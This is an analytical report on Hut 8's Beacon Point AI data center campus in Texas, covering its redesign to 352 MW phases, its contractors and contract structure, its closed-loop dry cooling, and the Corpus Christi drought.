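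Backup generators need an air permit from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, and a full application would show their number, size and fuel. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners* found that at least 38 Texas data centers had received minor air permits for on-site power since 2024, covering more than 2,100 backup diesel generators, or about 55 per site on average, although some sites will have far more than others. Hut 8's lease announcements and project page do not identify a permit for Beacon Point, and the project page also gives no battery capacity or floor area.

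Building records have not supplied the missing details. Texas requires developers to register large construction projects with its Department of Licensing and Regulation so that the state can check them for disabled access. Zabalist's *Texas Data Center Construction Projects* (2026) tracks 706 of these registrations for data centers. Nueces County is not in its table of the 14 counties with the largest totals, the smallest of which is $1.2 billion, and Beacon Point is not among its 15 featured projects. The county figures date from July and the lists are selective, so a later or smaller filing could be missing. Still, the county's absence from the table suggests that Hut 8 had not registered a multibillion-dollar building at the site by early July.

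NVIDIA's example, which has 972,500 square feet of floor on a 157-acre site, gives a rough idea of the building's size. Scaled in proportion to IT capacity, a 352 MW phase would have about 1.4 million square feet on 221 acres. Two phases would take up about 442 acres, leaving some 80 acres of Hut 8's land. Miller said that all 352 MW would be "under one roof", so a building of more than a million square feet is plausible.

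### Where the extra grid power came from

Hut 8's claim about land is easy to believe. If the floor area and the number of racks stayed the same, average power per rack had to rise by 57%. If the new racks are the 198 kW ones in NVIDIA's current design, the original racks would have averaged about 126 kW, within the 120 to 140 kW typical of the Blackwell racks NVIDIA was selling in 2025. If they are the 330 kW racks, the original average would have been 210 kW, well above anything in wide use at the time. The change therefore looks like a move from Blackwell-class racks to racks of about 200 kW in a building of much the same size.

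The claim about the "utility footprint" is true only if it refers to the whole campus. Hut 8 has not published a utility figure for the 224 MW design, but the ratios of utility to IT capacity at its two campuses allow an estimate. The 224 MW of computing would need about 302 MW from the grid at River Bend's ratio of 1.35, or about 318 MW at Beacon Point's 1.42. Hut 8 now gives the first phase about 500 MW of utility capacity, so the redesign probably added 180 to 200 MW to the building's share of the grid connection.

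Better cooling cannot explain the increase from 224 to 352 MW. A building that draws 302 or 318 MW from the grid could not supply 352 MW to its computers, even with no losses. For 500 MW to have been the right amount for the original building, the site would have needed 2.23 MW from the grid for every megawatt of computing, a very wasteful design for 2025 or 2026. MaxLPS cannot explain the increase either, because it raises the number of GPUs that can share a power budget, and the 352 MW is the power budget itself.

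"Utility footprint" most likely means the 1,000 MW that AEP Texas had agreed to deliver to the campus, though this is an inference. If so, Hut 8 could enlarge the first building without asking the utility for more power because it was using only part of that amount. Hut 8 may instead have set aside 500 MW for the first building from the start and left nearly 200 MW of it unused, but a company whose business is selling access to power would have little reason to do so. The term could also refer to the physical space for the substation and cables, but that would give investors less information about the project's value.

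If the shared limit is 1,000 MW, the redesign added little to the capacity of the whole campus. Three buildings of the original size would have had 672 MW of IT capacity and needed about 905 to 955 MW from the grid. The current plan has 704 MW in two buildings, only 5% more. This comparison assumes that Hut 8 would also have used the whole campus for AI under the earlier design, in which case most of the 57% increase per building is capacity that would otherwise have gone into a third building.

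Hut 8 still gained from the change. It has one fewer large building to construct, and it could lease more capacity at once. At the first lease's rate of about $27.8 million per megawatt over 15 years, a 224 MW building would have brought in about $6.2 billion instead of $9.8 billion. Some of the remaining $3.6 billion would have come later from another building, if Hut 8 found a tenant for it. In July, Hut 8 (2026) repeated the 57% figure and the reference to the "same land and utility footprint" when it announced the lease for the rest of the campus's power.

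### How many racks the first phase could hold

The tenant's hardware is undisclosed, but it is very likely to be NVIDIA's. In July, the Financial Times cited five people familiar with the deal as saying that NVIDIA itself had leased the campus, though Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Reuters, *Nvidia behind $50 billion lease on Texas data center, FT reports*, 2026). At the end of August, a source told Reuters that the AI company Anthropic had signed a $35 billion deal for computing at Hut 8's Nueces County site with Lambda, a cloud company that NVIDIA has invested in (CNA, *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says*, 2026). Slashdot's *Anthropic Signs $35 Billion Cloud Deal With Nvidia-Backed Lambda* (2026) quoted a report that Lambda would install NVIDIA chips there in a facility of roughly 350 MW, the size of one phase.

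The simplest way to estimate the number of racks is to divide the phase's IT capacity by the power of one rack. Another is to assume that Beacon Point's six data halls follow NVIDIA's pattern. The halls look similar in size. NVIDIA's example has four halls that share 240 MW, including cooling, or 60 MW each, while each of Beacon Point's would have about 59 MW of IT capacity. The example has 1,536 GPU racks in 96 scalable units of 16 racks each.

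| Method | GPU racks in one phase | GPUs, at 72 per rack |
|---|---|---|
| 352 MW ÷ 330 kW | about 1,070 | about 77,000 |
| 352 MW ÷ 198 kW | about 1,780 | about 128,000 |
| Six halls of 18 units | 1,728 | about 124,000 |
| Six halls of 24 units, with MaxLPS | 2,304 | about 166,000 |

Both rack counts are a little high for racks running at full power, because some of the 352 MW has to supply networking and storage. In NVIDIA's example, the Core accounts for about 9% of the combined load. Subtracting that share leaves about 970 or 1,620 racks.

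The 2,304 racks in the last row would need 456 MW if they all drew 198 kW at once, more than the campus would have. In NVIDIA's own example, 1,536 racks would likewise draw 304 MW at 198 kW each, well over the 240 MW that NVIDIA allows for the halls and their cooling. The example probably depends on MaxLPS, software that keeps the racks from all drawing full power at once, because it has 24 units in each hall, the number NVIDIA gives for the MaxLPS version. A tenant that wanted the most computing from a fixed supply could well use MaxLPS too.

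A count of about 1,700 racks best fits Hut 8's account. In a building of 1,728 racks, 224 MW would provide 130 kW per rack, close to the draw of the Blackwell racks, and 352 MW would provide 204 kW, close to the lower end of the DSX range. This assumes that Hut 8 copied the size of NVIDIA's halls. The tenant could also choose the 330 kW racks and install far fewer of them, or wait for a newer generation before filling the later halls.

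### What "designed to" DSX establishes

Hut 8 describes both phases as "designed to" the DSX reference architecture. In May it described Phase 1 as "engineered to" that architecture, as did its law firm, King & Spalding (2026). King & Spalding negotiated the construction contract with Jacobs for Hut 8, so it is not an independent source on the engineering.

To match the phrase, Hut 8 would have to plan for liquid cooling and racks of roughly 200 kW or more, along with floors, pipes and cables that can support them. A building designed for ordinary air-cooled servers would need extensive changes to meet that description. The increase from 224 to 352 MW also suggests that Hut 8 redesigned the building rather than just relabeling it.

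Hut 8 can follow NVIDIA's DSX design without adopting all of it, because NVIDIA tells developers that they can choose the parts that suit them and use equipment from other suppliers. For example, two DSX sites could differ in whether they have a large battery or software that adjusts their power demand to suit the grid. Beacon Point could also depart from the design on backup power if the tenant wanted its GPUs to keep running through an outage.

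NVIDIA's online marketplace lists equipment that the company has validated for AI factories, and makers of cooling units and batteries run qualification tests set by NVIDIA. The August overview does not describe a certificate for finished sites or an inspection that developers must pass before using the DSX name, and Hut 8 has not claimed to have such a certificate.

The tenant's acceptance of the building will therefore be a better test than the label. A tenant would normally want proof that the power and cooling systems can support its equipment before paying full rent, although Hut 8 has not published the tests in its lease. If the Financial Times is right about the tenant, the company that wrote the DSX design will also judge whether Beacon Point is good enough to use.

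## Who designs, builds and supplies the campus, May 2026

Hut 8 hired outside firms to design, build and equip the first phase of Beacon Point. The main firms are Jacobs, a Dallas engineering company with about 47,000 staff, and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centers. Both were already working on River Bend, Hut 8's campus in Louisiana. In its May announcement, Hut 8 called this arrangement its "repeatable delivery model".

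Hut 8 aims to give the same large companies the same jobs on each campus. It divides the jobs into technology, engineering and construction, and delivery of critical systems. It argues that assigning them in advance makes a project less likely to go wrong. Hut 8 calls the companies "Tier 1 counterparties", an informal phrase for big, established suppliers.

Jacobs and Vertiv carry over from River Bend, but the power company at Beacon Point is AEP Texas. River Bend's is Entergy, as Hut 8's law firm, King & Spalding (2026), noted on 30 April. Hut 8 can therefore reuse its building methods, but it has to start again with the grid connection at each site.

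| Partner | Role at Beacon Point | What is contracted | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs | Lead for engineering, procurement and construction management | A multibillion-dollar agreement for Phase 1 | Exact value, how the price works, any cap, penalties for delay |
| Vertiv | Critical power and cooling systems | A supporting role alongside Jacobs | Products, quantities, order value, and whether Jacobs or Hut 8 is the buyer |
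| NVIDIA | Technology partner | No contract announced under that label | What help it gives and on what terms |
| AEP Texas | Utility | Grid connection of up to 1,000 MW | Line voltage and grid upgrades |
| Corpus Christi Regional Economic Development Corporation | Local supporter | No contract announced | Any practical help it gave the project |

The development corporation has no announced part in the construction. Groups like it try to attract employers to a region and connect them with local governments, landowners and training colleges. Its chief executive, Aaron Bowman, said in Hut 8's release that the project suited the region's "assets and workforce capabilities" and that his organization was pleased to support it. Neither the May announcement nor the notice the corporation posted for Hut 8 mentions a tax break or other incentive. Bowman's statement is evidence that local business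 leaders welcomed the campus, but he was not vouching for its design or schedule.

### What an EPCM contractor does

On 12 May, Jacobs (2026) announced that Hut 8 had awarded it a contract for engineering, procurement and construction management (EPCM). In the usual form of EPCM, the owner signs the contracts with builders and suppliers and pays one firm to design the project and run it on the owner's behalf. The work goes roughly like this:

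1. Engineers turn the owner's requirements, such as 352 MW of IT capacity, into drawings, specifications, a budget and a schedule.
2. They pick out the equipment that takes longest to make, often transformers, switchgear and generators, so that the owner can order it before the design is complete.
3. They split the rest of the job into packages, such as earthworks, foundations, steel and electrical installation. They invite bids for each package and recommend a winner, and the owner signs the contract.
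4. On site, the EPCM firm coordinates the contractors, inspects their work and checks their invoices before the owner pays.
5. The firm then oversees commissioning, in which crews test each piece of equipment, then each system, and finally the whole facility under load.

The owner normally pays the EPCM firm for its time plus a fee. Building can start before the design is finished, and the owner can change the design without reopening a single large contract. This would have appealed to Hut 8, which had just redesigned its first building. But the owner doesn't know the final cost until it has signed the last package, and it pays the extra cost if steel gets more expensive or an electrical contractor falls behind. The firm is usually liable only for its own mistakes, and only up to a limit.

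Under a fixed-price contract to design and build, one company promises a finished facility for a set sum by a set date. It hires the subcontractors and pays the difference if they cost more than expected. If it finishes late, it usually owes the owner liquidated damages, a sum agreed in advance for each day of delay. The contractor charges more for taking these risks and wants the design settled early. The owner still pays for changes it requests and for most delays it causes, which could include grid power arriving late.

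Many large projects use an arrangement in between. The contractor designs and builds the facility, the owner reimburses the contractor's costs and pays a fee, and the contractor bears any cost above an agreed maximum.

| | Usual EPCM | Design-build with a maximum price | Design-build at a fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hires the builders? | Owner | Contractor | Contractor |
| Who pays if costs rise? | Owner | Owner up to the maximum, then contractor | Contractor |
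| Who keeps the savings if costs fall? | Owner | Owner, or both sides | Contractor |
| Who bears the cost of delay? | Mostly owner | Often contractor, up to a limit | Contractor, up to a limit |

### What Jacobs has probably taken on

The EPCM label seems to understate Jacobs' responsibility at Beacon Point. On 6 May, King & Spalding (2026) called the contract a "multi-billion dollar construction agreement" with Jacobs Project Management Co. On 11 May, the headline of the firm's *Scott Greer, Gregg Jacobson and Pedro Claussen counsel Hut 8* (2026) referred to two "design-build agreements" with Jacobs for AI data centers, which must be those for River Bend and Beacon Point.

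The size of the contract also indicates that it includes much of the construction work or equipment, which an owner would buy separately under ordinary EPCM. "Multi-billion" should mean at least $2 billion, or 47% of the $4.25 billion bond that Hut 8 raised for Phase 1. A fee for design and management is normally a small fraction of a project's cost, and even a generous 10% of the bond would be only $425 million.

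River Bend is a more detailed precedent. According to King & Spalding, Jacobs is responsible there for everything from the design to the final tests, and itself hired Vertiv to supply the equipment. Yet Jacobs' *Powering the Next Generation of AI Infrastructure*, a project page that calls the Texas site "Beacon Hill", describes the company's job at both campuses as EPCM. Jacobs evidently uses the term for a contract that its client's lawyers call design-build. It may be describing the services it provides rather than the legal form of the deal, or it may prefer a label that sounds less risky to its shareholders, since a 10% overrun on a $2 billion fixed-price contract would cost it $200 million.

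Even if the Beacon Point contract is design-build, the price could be fixed, capped or open-ended. The May statements from Hut 8, Jacobs and King & Spalding do not give an exact price, a cap or a penalty for delay. Hut 8 did not attach the construction contract to its securities filing on the second lease in July.

On balance, Jacobs has probably accepted a fixed or maximum price for at least a large part of Phase 1. The bonds give some indirect evidence of this. Hut 8 reported in June that they were non-recourse, so bondholders can claim the project's assets but not Hut 8's other assets. If Phase 1 ran far over budget and Hut 8 declined to put in more money, bondholders could be left with a half-finished building. Lenders facing that risk usually want a strong contractor to carry much of the cost and schedule risk. King & Spalding called the River Bend agreement "a key part" of that project's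 success in getting investment-grade construction financing.

Some risk remains with the project. The bonds are rated Baa2, the second-lowest investment grade on Moody's scale and five steps below the equivalent of AA−, which Hut 8 gives as the tenant's minimum rating. The amount of debt could explain the gap, among other things, but construction is an obvious possibility because the tenant's promise to pay is worth less to bondholders if the building is late.

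At the estimated first-year rent of $527 million, each month of delay to all of Phase 1 would cost about $44 million in rent, or $7.3 million for each of six equal data halls. As a hypothetical example, if Jacobs had a $2 billion contract and owed at most 10% of it for finishing late, that $200 million would cover about four and a half months of rent on the whole phase. Hut 8 and its bondholders would bear any further loss. Hut 8 might also owe the tenant compensation, depending on the lease.

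Hut 8 chose Jacobs without competitive bidding, which Jacobs calls a "sole source" award. Skipping the bidding probably saved months. King & Spalding (2025) dated the River Bend agreement to 16 December 2025, and Hut 8 announced Jacobs' role at Beacon Point less than five months later. But without a rival bid, Hut 8 had a weaker check on the price, although it could compare it with the River Bend contract, which was also with Jacobs.

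In May, the construction agreement covered only the first phase. Jacobs wrote that the grid agreement for the whole campus created a "pathway" to more work, but the company had no contract for that work. Jacobs gave only "2027" for energization and commissioning, while Hut 8 named specific quarters. That may just be cautious wording, but Jacobs had not publicly committed to those quarters.

### Vertiv and factory-built equipment

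Vertiv makes much of the equipment between a data center's substation and its computers. Its power products include switchgear, batteries and electronics for uninterruptible power supplies, and busways, which are enclosed metal bars that carry current along rows of racks. For cooling, it makes chillers and coolant distribution units. The distribution units use pumps and heat exchangers to move heat from the liquid in the racks to a separate water loop in the building.

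At River Bend, Vertiv is supplying what King & Spalding called "the complete equipment solution" under the name OneCore, Vertiv's system of prefabricated data center modules. Factory workers mount equipment on a frame or inside an enclosure, connect the wiring and pipes, test the assembly and send it to the site, where crews set it on a prepared base and connect it to the adjacent modules.

Most of the time saved comes from building the electrical rooms in a factory while crews do the groundwork on site. If groundwork takes six months and fitting out an electrical room takes eight (illustrative figures, not Hut 8's), doing one after the other takes 14 months. Overlapping them might take eight months plus a few weeks to connect everything. The factory can also find a wiring fault before the module leaves, when it is easier to fix. The site needs fewer electricians and pipefitters, which helps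 on the Gulf coast, where refineries and gas export plants hire the same trades.

Prefabrication also forces earlier decisions, because moving a cable in 40 finished modules takes far more work than moving it on a drawing. A mistake in a standard module can appear in every copy. Hut 8's late change from 224 to 352 MW would have cost far more if Vertiv had already begun making equipment for the smaller design.

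In Hut 8's release, Vertiv's chief executive, Giordano Albertazzi, said the company was applying its manufacturing, supply chain and engineering expertise to Beacon Point. He spoke of bringing "power, cooling, and deployment execution at scale" but named no product, quantity or delivery date. Hut 8 described Vertiv's role only as "supporting critical digital infrastructure systems".

OneCore is a reasonable guess for Beacon Point too, because Jacobs plans to reuse design elements from River Bend there. It is also unknown who will buy the equipment, which matters more. If Jacobs buys it, as at River Bend, Hut 8 can hold Jacobs alone responsible for a late delivery from Vertiv. If Hut 8 buys it directly, Jacobs could ask for more time and money whenever Vertiv ran late, and Hut 8 would have to deal with both of its main contractors over the delay.

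### What "technology partner" means for NVIDIA

NVIDIA has the least defined role of the companies involved. Hut 8 wrote in a May release that NVIDIA was "engaged as technology partner". The summary below the headline named AEP, Vertiv and Jacobs as Tier 1 counterparties and mentioned NVIDIA only for its DSX design. The release quoted the heads of Jacobs and Vertiv, but nobody from NVIDIA.

The label could therefore mean close engineering support, such as reviewing drawings and sharing details of future racks, or little more than access to a design that NVIDIA also offers to other developers. The release does not mention an investment, loan or guarantee from NVIDIA. At River Bend, by contrast, Google has agreed to cover the lease payments of the tenant, a smaller company called Fluidstack, if necessary, according to King & Spalding.

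NVIDIA's main commitment to the campus may be as its tenant. If the Financial Times was right in July that NVIDIA is the undisclosed tenant, it owes $9.8 billion in rent on each phase, or $19.6 billion in all. The "$50 billion" in Reuters' headline about that report matches the value of both leases with every renewal ($25.1 billion each), but the tenant can decline the renewals.

As tenant, NVIDIA would have a strong reason to help Hut 8 finish on time, but it could also complicate the construction contract. NVIDIA revises DSX as its chips change, and a tenant that wanted the latest version would be asking to change a building already under construction. Even a fixed-price contractor can normally charge extra for such changes, and Hut 8 would have to pass the cost on to the tenant or pay it itself.

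### The digital twin

A digital twin is a computer model of a facility that engineers can run as a simulation. It starts with the three-dimensional drawings and adds how each part behaves, such as how much current a cable can carry, how a pump responds to pressure and when the control software opens a valve. After the facility opens, operators can feed in its sensor readings and compare the real facility with the model.

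Jacobs plans to use a "newly released" digital twin at Beacon Point to simulate critical equipment. It expects this to make commissioning less risky and help the campus earn revenue sooner. Jacobs did not list the tests it would run.

The simplest use is to find parts that would collide. Liquid-cooled halls have large pipes as well as heavy cables, and discovering on a screen that two of them overlap is much cheaper than discovering it during construction. Engineers can also simulate an electrical fault and check that the nearest circuit breaker opens first, so a short circuit in one row does not cut power to the whole hall.

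Cooling failures are harder to work out by hand because many things change at once. If a 59 MW hall had 1,000 cubic meters of water in its cooling loop, and the chillers stopped while the pumps and computers kept running, the water would warm by about 0.85°C a minute, assuming it absorbed all the heat. A 10°C margin would last about 12 minutes. A digital twin can repeat this calculation for each pipe and rack, using the actual water volume and chiller restart time. Engineers can then see whether some racks would overheat early, and add water storage or change the controls before anyone installs the pipes.

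They can also connect the real control software to the simulated building and test how it handles failures. This is probably the most useful test for a project on a tight schedule, because control faults otherwise tend to emerge during commissioning, when the building is nearly complete and every week of delay postpones rent.

The model's accuracy depends on the data entered, so if a supplier overstates a pump's capacity, the simulation will repeat the error. It can't detect poor welds or speed up a late transformer delivery, and engineers have to guess how power demand will fluctuate with the tenant's AI workloads. Jacobs' announcement gives no results from earlier projects that used the twin. The technique is credible, but the claim that it will bring forward revenue at Beacon Point is still promotional.

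### Building the second campus before the first is finished

Using the same team again lets engineers reuse drawings, buyers work with suppliers they already know, and lawyers start from a contract that both sides have accepted. Investors seem comfortable with the approach too. On its August results call, Hut 8 (2026) said that the Beacon Point bonds were rated one notch above River Bend's. They also paid a premium over benchmark interest rates 0.2 percentage points smaller than River Bend's, which saves about $8.5 million a year on $4.25 billion. But the two projects have different tenants, so the better terms may have little to do with Jacobs and Vertiv.

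It is premature for Jacobs to call what it will bring from Louisiana "proven design elements". River Bend, the campus there, was not running in May 2026, and its structural steel did not start going up until June. The elements may be proven in that engineers have designed them and suppliers have priced them, but nobody had yet tested them together in a working River Bend data hall.

Hut 8 expects the first data hall at River Bend, in Louisiana, in the second quarter of 2027 and the first at Beacon Point in the third. Crews at Beacon Point can learn from River Bend's foundations and steelwork, but they will learn much less from its commissioning, when the systems are tested together. If tests at River Bend in spring 2027 show that a set of pumps is too small, the same pumps will probably already be in place at Beacon Point.

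Beacon Point's first phase is larger than River Bend, and Hut 8 redesigned it late for denser racks. Such differences reduce the time Hut 8 saves by repeating a design, but they also make it less likely that one mistake affects both campuses.

Relying on the same suppliers creates a similar problem. By May, Hut 8 had leased 597 MW of IT capacity across the two campuses for about $16.8 billion, and it depended on Jacobs and Vertiv to deliver all of it. Both are large companies, so a complete failure is unlikely. A staff shortage is more plausible, because the Louisiana and Texas sites could need the best commissioning engineers in the same few months. A delay at one Vertiv factory could also hold up both sites. Using different firms would reduce these risks, but Hut 8 would lose much of the speed that led it to use the same team again. Its May release lists "dependency on contractors" among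 the risks of construction.

On the August call, Hut 8's head of investor relations, Mark Eidelman, asked Genoot about investors' concern that the company had "not yet delivered projects of this scale on this timeline". Genoot replied that on-time delivery is the company's first priority, that all the work runs on a single schedule with conservative assumptions, and that Hut 8 has repeatedly brought large sites into service before.

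The last reason is the strongest because it refers to something Hut 8 has done, but much of that experience comes from bitcoin mining, where the buildings are simpler and the customer can tolerate interruptions. The schedule could also be good evidence if Hut 8 published it and showed how much spare time it contains. Making delivery a priority gives Hut 8 a motive to finish on time, but most developers whose projects ran late had the same motive.

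In addition to building with partners, Hut 8 is beginning its first in-house build-out for the 200 MW project it announced on 1 December, EconoTimes reported.

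## Cooling and water use in a drought, June 2026

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so each phase of Beacon Point will have to remove up to 352 MW of heat. Many data centers do this by evaporating water. That would have been hard to defend in Nueces County in June 2026, when Corpus Christi had banned lawn watering and its two main reservoirs were less than 15% full.

Hut 8 has promised to use no municipal water for cooling during the facility's life. Its project page describes a closed-loop system, in which the same liquid circulates through sealed pipes. The company plans to fill the system once with water from outside the county and expects that water to last about four to seven years. Restrooms, sinks and similar needs would take about 10,000 gallons of municipal water a day in each phase. Hailey Miller, Hut 8's regulatory affairs director, told KRIS 6 News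 on 8 June that the company would "under no circumstance" break its cooling promise, even in a water emergency.

### How the heat leaves the building

In NVIDIA's DSX design, which Hut 8 says both phases will follow, heat travels from the chips to the outdoor air in four steps.

1. Liquid flows through metal cold plates that sit directly on the chips. According to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, the liquid is 75% water and 25% propylene glycol, a common antifreeze. It enters at up to 45°C (113°F) and leaves at about 55°C.
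2. Pumps in a coolant distribution unit send the warm liquid through a heat exchanger, a stack of thin metal plates with the building's own water circuit on the other side. Heat crosses the metal, but the liquids never mix. This keeps dirt from the building's large pipes out of the narrow channels on the chips.
3. The building's circuit carries the heat outside to dry coolers, which are large radiators with fans.
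4. If the outdoor air is too warm, chillers remove the rest of the heat. A chiller is a refrigeration machine whose compressors can move heat from a liquid into air that is hotter than the liquid.

A data center with a "closed loop" can still evaporate millions of gallons of water if its sealed indoor pipes send their heat to cooling towers. Hut 8's other commitments rule out evaporative cooling at Beacon Point, because evaporating 10,000 gallons a day would remove only about 1 MW of heat, even if none of the water went to the restrooms. The campus must therefore use dry coolers, air-cooled chillers or both.

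Hut 8 does not name the outdoor cooling equipment on its project page, and Miller did not name it in her June interview. Jacobs (2026), Beacon Point's lead contractor, wrote a preliminary noise assessment for Project Tango, a proposed data center in Loxahatchee, Florida, with 600 MW of IT capacity. Dry coolers would do most of the cooling there, with one air-cooled chiller for each of the five buildings. Nueces County is also hot and humid, so the same combination could suit it, although Hut 8 may have chosen differently.

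### The heat balance

A short calculation gives the amount of liquid that has to circulate. Warming a kilogram of water by 1°C takes about 4.19 kilojoules, and 352 MW is 352,000 kilojoules a second. With NVIDIA's 10°C rise:

352,000 ÷ (4.19 × 10) ≈ 8,400 kilograms per second

One phase would need a coolant flow of about 8.4 cubic meters (2,200 gallons) per second, according to an illustrative calculation that treats the coolant as pure water. A glycol mixture would have to flow a few percent faster. The system reuses all of this liquid, so it can consume almost no water even with such a large flow.

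Evaporation needs much less water at any moment but loses it to the air. Turning a kilogram of warm water into vapor absorbs about 2,430 kilojoules, as much heat as 58 kilograms of water absorb by warming 10°C. If evaporation removed all the heat from one phase:

352,000 ÷ 2,430 ≈ 145 kilograms per second ≈ 3.3 million gallons a day

This estimate is also illustrative and assumes that the computers run at full load all day. A real cooling tower also warms the air directly, which reduces evaporation, but its operators have to drain some water to stop minerals from building up. NVIDIA's figure for conventional towers is roughly 2.6 million gallons per megawatt per year, or about 2.5 million gallons a day for 352 MW. By either method, Hut 8's choice of cooling saves millions of gallons a day.

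### The fill, and how often Hut 8 will repeat it

Miller told KRIS 6 News that the system would hold about 1.8 million gallons, which Hut 8 would truck in. She was describing the 352 MW building, six weeks before Hut 8 leased the second phase, so the figure probably covers only one phase. If so, the campus would need about 3.6 million gallons.

A volume of 1.8 million gallons is plausible for a system of this size. At a flow of 8.4 cubic meters a second, it would pass once around a single circuit in about 13.5 minutes. Delivering it would take 300 truckloads of 6,000 gallons each, probably spread over months as crews finish one data hall after another.

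"Filled once" is accurate only for the first few years. KRIS 6 News' *Hut 8 signs $9.8 billion lease for AI data center campus* reported in May that the water should last four to seven years "before needing replacement". Coolant has to be replaced because the additives that prevent corrosion and bacterial growth gradually break down. Over the 15-year lease, each phase would need three or four fills, including the first, for a total of 5.4 to 7.2 million gallons. This is an average of roughly 700 to 1,200 gallons a day over the life of each fill. NVIDIA describes a loop that runs on a single fill for the life of the facility, so Hut 8's estimate is more cautious.

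On its project page, Hut 8 gives no figure for the water needed to cover leaks and repairs, or for the water crews need during construction to control dust and flush the new pipes. It also does not explain how it would dispose of the old liquid, which would need treatment or recycling if it contained glycol.

Hut 8 has described the source of the fill only as "outside Nueces County", which does not rule out Corpus Christi's strained water system. According to the city's *Water Supply Dashboard*, the system serves seven counties and draws on distant supplies such as Lake Texana and the Colorado River. A truck could therefore fill up from the same system in another county. Hut 8 also promises "no draw from local sources", which should exclude this, but it does not define "local". KRIS 6 News reported that company representatives told the Calallen school board in August that Hut 8 was sourcing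 its own water. The report did not identify a supplier.

One 1.8-million-gallon fill is less than 2% of what the region used on an average day in July, so the stakes are low. At River Bend, by comparison, Hut 8 is paying for new local water infrastructure. The Energy Mag's *Hut 8 to fund $16 million water infrastructure project* reported that the company would transfer this infrastructure to the parish and draw its own cooling water from outside the main residential aquifer.

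### The cost of avoiding evaporation

A dry cooler always leaves the liquid at least a few degrees warmer than the outdoor air, while evaporation can cool water below the air temperature. A dry cooler also has to move a lot of air, because air holds so little heat. Removing 352 MW with air that warms by 10°C would take about 30,000 cubic meters of air a second, and the fans use electricity and make noise.

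Warm coolant makes dry cooling practical in a hot climate. If the liquid reaches the racks at 45°C, and the heat exchanger and dry coolers need temperature differences of 4°C and 6°C respectively, the dry coolers could provide all the cooling until the outdoor air reached 35°C (95°F). These differences are assumptions, and Hut 8 could reduce them by buying larger equipment.

Summer afternoons in Corpus Christi are often around 34°C or 35°C, so a system like this would be near its limit on ordinary August days and beyond it in a heat wave. Hot air from one row of coolers can also drift into the next, which lowers the limit by a degree or more. At night and for most of the rest of the year, the chillers serving the computers could stay off.

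NVIDIA's cooling director, Ali Heydari, said chillers might be needed for "maybe 1% of the year" in some climates, or about 88 hours. Beacon Point could well need them for longer. If the air were too hot for four hours on 60 days, for example, chillers would run for 240 hours, or 2.7% of the year. NVIDIA warns that the need depends on location and contrasts the Scottish Highlands with Phoenix. CoolIT Systems' *Warm Water Cooling and AI* (2026) argues that sites will still need chillers for the worst conditions, even with 45°C water. CoolIT has a commercial interest because it sells cooling equipment, but its point fits the Texas coast.

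The tenant's choice of liquid temperature affects the need for chillers more than the weather does. If the tenant wanted liquid at 30°C, perhaps to run older equipment, then under the same assumptions the campus would need chillers whenever the air was above 20°C, which in south Texas is more than half the year.

Running chillers occasionally adds little to annual electricity use. On a 37°C afternoon, the dry coolers in the first example would leave the liquid 2°C too warm, so the chillers would have to remove a fifth of the heat, about 70 MW. If they move four units of heat for each unit of electricity, a reasonable assumption for hot weather, they would draw about 18 MW. Over 240 hours, they would use 0.14% as much energy as the computers would use in a year at full load. If the chillers had to remove all the heat, they would draw 88 MW.

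The chillers' larger cost is the grid capacity they take up, since the connection has to cover the hottest hour. Each phase has 148 MW more utility capacity than IT capacity, which is enough for 88 MW of chillers plus pumps, fans and losses. But capacity reserved for chillers can't power computers. At the first lease's rate of $27.8 million per megawatt over 15 years, another 18 MW of computing would earn about $500 million. This helps explain why developers often choose evaporative cooling where water is plentiful.

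Hut 8 loses less by doing without cooling towers on the humid Gulf coast than it would in a desert, because humid air takes up less moisture and the towers work less well there. The bigger problem is that Beacon Point's chillers would need the most power on hot afternoons, when air conditioners across Texas are also running hard.

Dry cooling also moves some water use to power plants. Gas, coal and nuclear plants boil water to drive turbines, and many evaporate more water to condense the steam afterward. It is uncertain how much water plants would use to supply Beacon Point, partly because Hut 8 has not named its electricity source. *Data centers use lots of water and power* (Hunt and McAfee, 2026) reported that Texas officials did not know how much water data centers use, and *Data Center Water Use in Texas Impossible to Quantify* (Martin, 2026) found that operators were worried about confidentiality.

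At full computing load and a power usage effectiveness of 1.2, each phase would draw an average of 422 MW. If all of that power came from efficient gas plants with cooling towers, which evaporate very roughly 200 gallons per megawatt-hour, the plants would consume about 2 million gallons a day for each phase. The real figure should be lower, since wind turbines and solar panels use almost no water and supply a large share of Texas's power, but generating Beacon Point's electricity will probably still use far more water than the campus itself. Much of that water may come from parts of Texas with no connection to Corpus Christi's reservoirs.

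Dry cooling still saves water overall. At the same 200 gallons per megawatt-hour, power plants would use 17.6 million gallons a year to run 88 MW of chillers for 1,000 hours. Evaporative cooling would use that much at Beacon Point in less than six days.

### The regional drought

Corpus Christi supplies water to about 500,000 people and one of the country's largest petrochemical corridors. Martinez (2026) reported in *Floods delay Corpus Christi’s water emergency until 2028* that five years of drought had drained the city's two main reservoirs, Choke Canyon and Lake Corpus Christi. More than 95% of the city's supply comes from surface water, so it had few alternatives.

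Stage 1 is the city's mildest set of drought restrictions, and Stage 3 is much stricter. The most severe measure is the Level 1 Water Emergency, formerly called Stage 4, which the city declares when it is 180 days from being unable to meet water demand. The looming "stage 1" emergency mentioned in the KRIS 6 report of 8 June was evidently a Level 1 Water Emergency.

A Level 1 emergency would cut water allocations by 25% for all customers, including industry. According to the City of Corpus Christi's *City Council Gives Final Approval of Level 1 Water Emergency Policies* (2026), customers who exceed their reduced allocation would pay a surcharge of $4 per 1,000 gallons, rising to $8 once they pass their normal use. When the council approved these rules, the city expected to declare the emergency in December 2026.

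On 23 June, the two reservoirs were at 14.8% of their combined capacity even after a month of rain, KZTV reported. The city moved its forecast for Level 1 to September 2027. The city's *Corpus Christi Water Provides Update on Level 1 Water Emergency Projections* credited the rain and a new groundwater program. Floods upstream in July then sent far more water into the reservoirs, especially Choke Canyon. By 28 July the forecast was September 2028, according to the City of Corpus Christi's *Water Supply Update No. 67* (2026), which did not yet count inflows the city expected over the following week.

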